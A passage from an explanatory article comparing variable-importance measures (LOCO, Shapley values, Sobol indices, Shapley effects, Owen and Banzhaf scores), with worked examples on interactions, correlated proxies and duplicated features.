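Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO and take much more computation, but offer little beyond it. They see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, which turns the 0.76 above back into 4. If the feature is an exact copy of another, the corrected score is undefined because it becomes 0 divided by 0. Another version estimates what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the rest,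 but its estimates are more biased, and it relies on predictions for combinations of values that may be rare in the data.

### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Sobol indices measure how much of an output's variance comes from each input. For an output Y, the two most common are

first-order index of Xi = Var(E[Y | Xi])

total index of Xi = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)]

The first-order index is the variance that Xi explains by itself. The total index is the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. It equals LOCO, apart from noise in the outcome. Shapley effects are Shapley values with v(S) equal to the variance that the inputs in S explain. Dividing any of these by Var(Y) expresses it as a fraction of the total variance.

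The function f = X1·X2, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, has variance 1. Knowing X1 alone doesn't help to predict f, because the expected value of X1·X2 given X1 is X1 × 0 = 0. Both first-order indices are therefore 0. If X2 is known, the remaining variance is X2² × Var(X1) = X2², which averages 1, so both total indices are 1. Each Shapley effect is 0.5, because an input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second.

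The table compares this with two sums, as fractions of each output's variance.

| | First-order indices | Shapley effects | Total indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1·X2, independent | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| X1 + X2, independent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| X1 + X2, correlation 0.9 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.05 |

When inputs are independent, the first-order index leaves out everything an input contributes jointly with others, the total index includes all of it for every input involved, and the Shapley effect lies between them. When two inputs are correlated, each predicts the sum well by itself but adds little once the other is known, so the order reverses, with high first-order indices and low total indices.

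The Shapley effects are 0.5 in all three rows, so they don't show whether inputs interact, overlap or act separately. The two Sobol indices together do, at least in these simple cases. An input's total index is above its first-order index if it interacts with another input and below it if it overlaps with another. When inputs both interact and overlap, these differences can offset each other.

### Should a proxy get credit?

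Recent comparisons disagree about how to score features that are merely correlated with something important. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes the minimal rule that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. In the paper's example, the outcome depends on one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. If the outcome's variance is 1, the Shapley values are 0.82 and 0.18, which violates the rule because the second feature should score zero. LOCO satisfies the rule, with scores of 0.64 and 0.

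Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest that completeness may distort importance when features are correlated or interact, but the fixed total is not the cause, as in the earlier example of an unused input. Marginal contribution importance has no fixed total, and it gives the second feature 0.36, twice its Shapley value, because the feature can predict that much by itself.

They also accept that discounting correlated features is sometimes appropriate. For example, a house's floor area and number of rooms overlap, so discounting both makes sense for someone who wants to know what each adds to a price estimate, but not for someone who just wants useful predictors. Their framework assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. If the data included an exact copy of a feature, the minimal rule would give both copies zero, whereas marginal contribution importance would give both full credit.

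*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) combines an interaction with a proxy. The outcome is Z·W plus noise, where Z and W are independent, and Q is a noisy proxy for Z. When the correlation between Q and Z is 0.8, the scores are as follows.

| | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley effects | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

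Q gets some Shapley credit because it helps when W is known and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't regard this as an error, since the measures are used to answer different questions. They recommend single-feature scores for screening or for finding a cheap substitute, LOCO for deciding whether another measurement is worth collecting, and Shapley scores for dividing credit among several correlated measurements of the same thing.

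### What a fixed total is good for

Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. A fixed total helps explain at least part of it. If the outcome's variance is 10, the feature gets 72 percent of that variance under Shapley's rule for dividing joint contributions. The rule is a convention, but the unit is clear. LOCO also has a clear unit, the increase in squared error, but its scores are not shares of a total. For example, when the outcome is the product X1·X2, both inputs have a LOCO of 100 percent.

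A fixed total can also reveal that an explanation omits a feature. If an explanation of the earlier product, x1·x2·x3 = 24, lists only x1 and x2, their Shapley values sum to 16, which is 8 short of the total, so a reader can tell that the list is incomplete. Their leave-one-out effects are 24 each, and a reader can't tell from these that there is a third input. The check detects only the net omitted amount, since omitted contributions can cancel.

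The most practical benefit of a fixed total is that scores can be summed over groups of features. After the duplication in the three-feature example, the Shapley values of the four copies of f1 add up to 0.59, close to the original 0.65, so a reader who knows that the copies belong together can recover most of the lost credit. For the same copies, the gains from being last add up to 0, and the marginal contribution scores add up to 3.0, over three times the information available.

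The Shapley sum is still approximate, because splitting a feature into copies also changes the scores of the others. The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues include in their comparison, avoids this by dividing the total among groups first, then each group's share among its members. If the copies of f1 form one group, they receive 0.65 together, and f2 and f3 keep 0.15 each. This keeps the fixed total and preserves the ranking of groups, but someone has to define the groups in advance. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across different groupings, because each grouping creates a different game.

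People can also restore a fixed total by accident when they convert scores into percentages for a chart. In the three-feature example, f1 starts with 60 percent of the total marginal contribution score. After the duplication, each copy has 21 percent, although its score hasn't changed.

### Choosing a measure for a multi-role feature

In the two-output network from the first section, A = 2x1 + x2 and B = 2x1 + x3. Suppose the inputs vary independently across a population, each with a variance of 1, so that A has a variance of 5. The table shows how much of this variance each measure attributes to x1, with and without an exact copy of x1 in the data.

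| Question | Measure | Score of x1 for A | With a copy of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does x1 predict by itself? | First-order index | 4 | 4 |
| What is the most it can add to any group? | Marginal contribution importance | 4 | 4 |
| What does it add to a random group, on average? | Banzhaf score | 4 | 2 |
| What is its share of the variance? | Shapley effect | 4 | 2 |
| What would we lose without it? | LOCO, total index | 4 | 0 |

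Every number in the table is a score for A alone, so giving up the fixed total does not show that x1 also serves B. Seeing that requires scoring B as well, or combining the outputs. If A and B are in the same unit, adding the variance explained in each gives x1 a score of 8 without the copy, compared with 1 each for x2 and x3.

Combining the outputs doesn't help if the measure fails to detect the feature in each of them. With the copy present, the LOCO of x1 is 0 for A, for B and for both together, because the copy can take over both roles. To find out whether the network can do without the information in x1, an engineer has to remove both x1 and its copy, which loses 4 of the 5 units of variance in each output.
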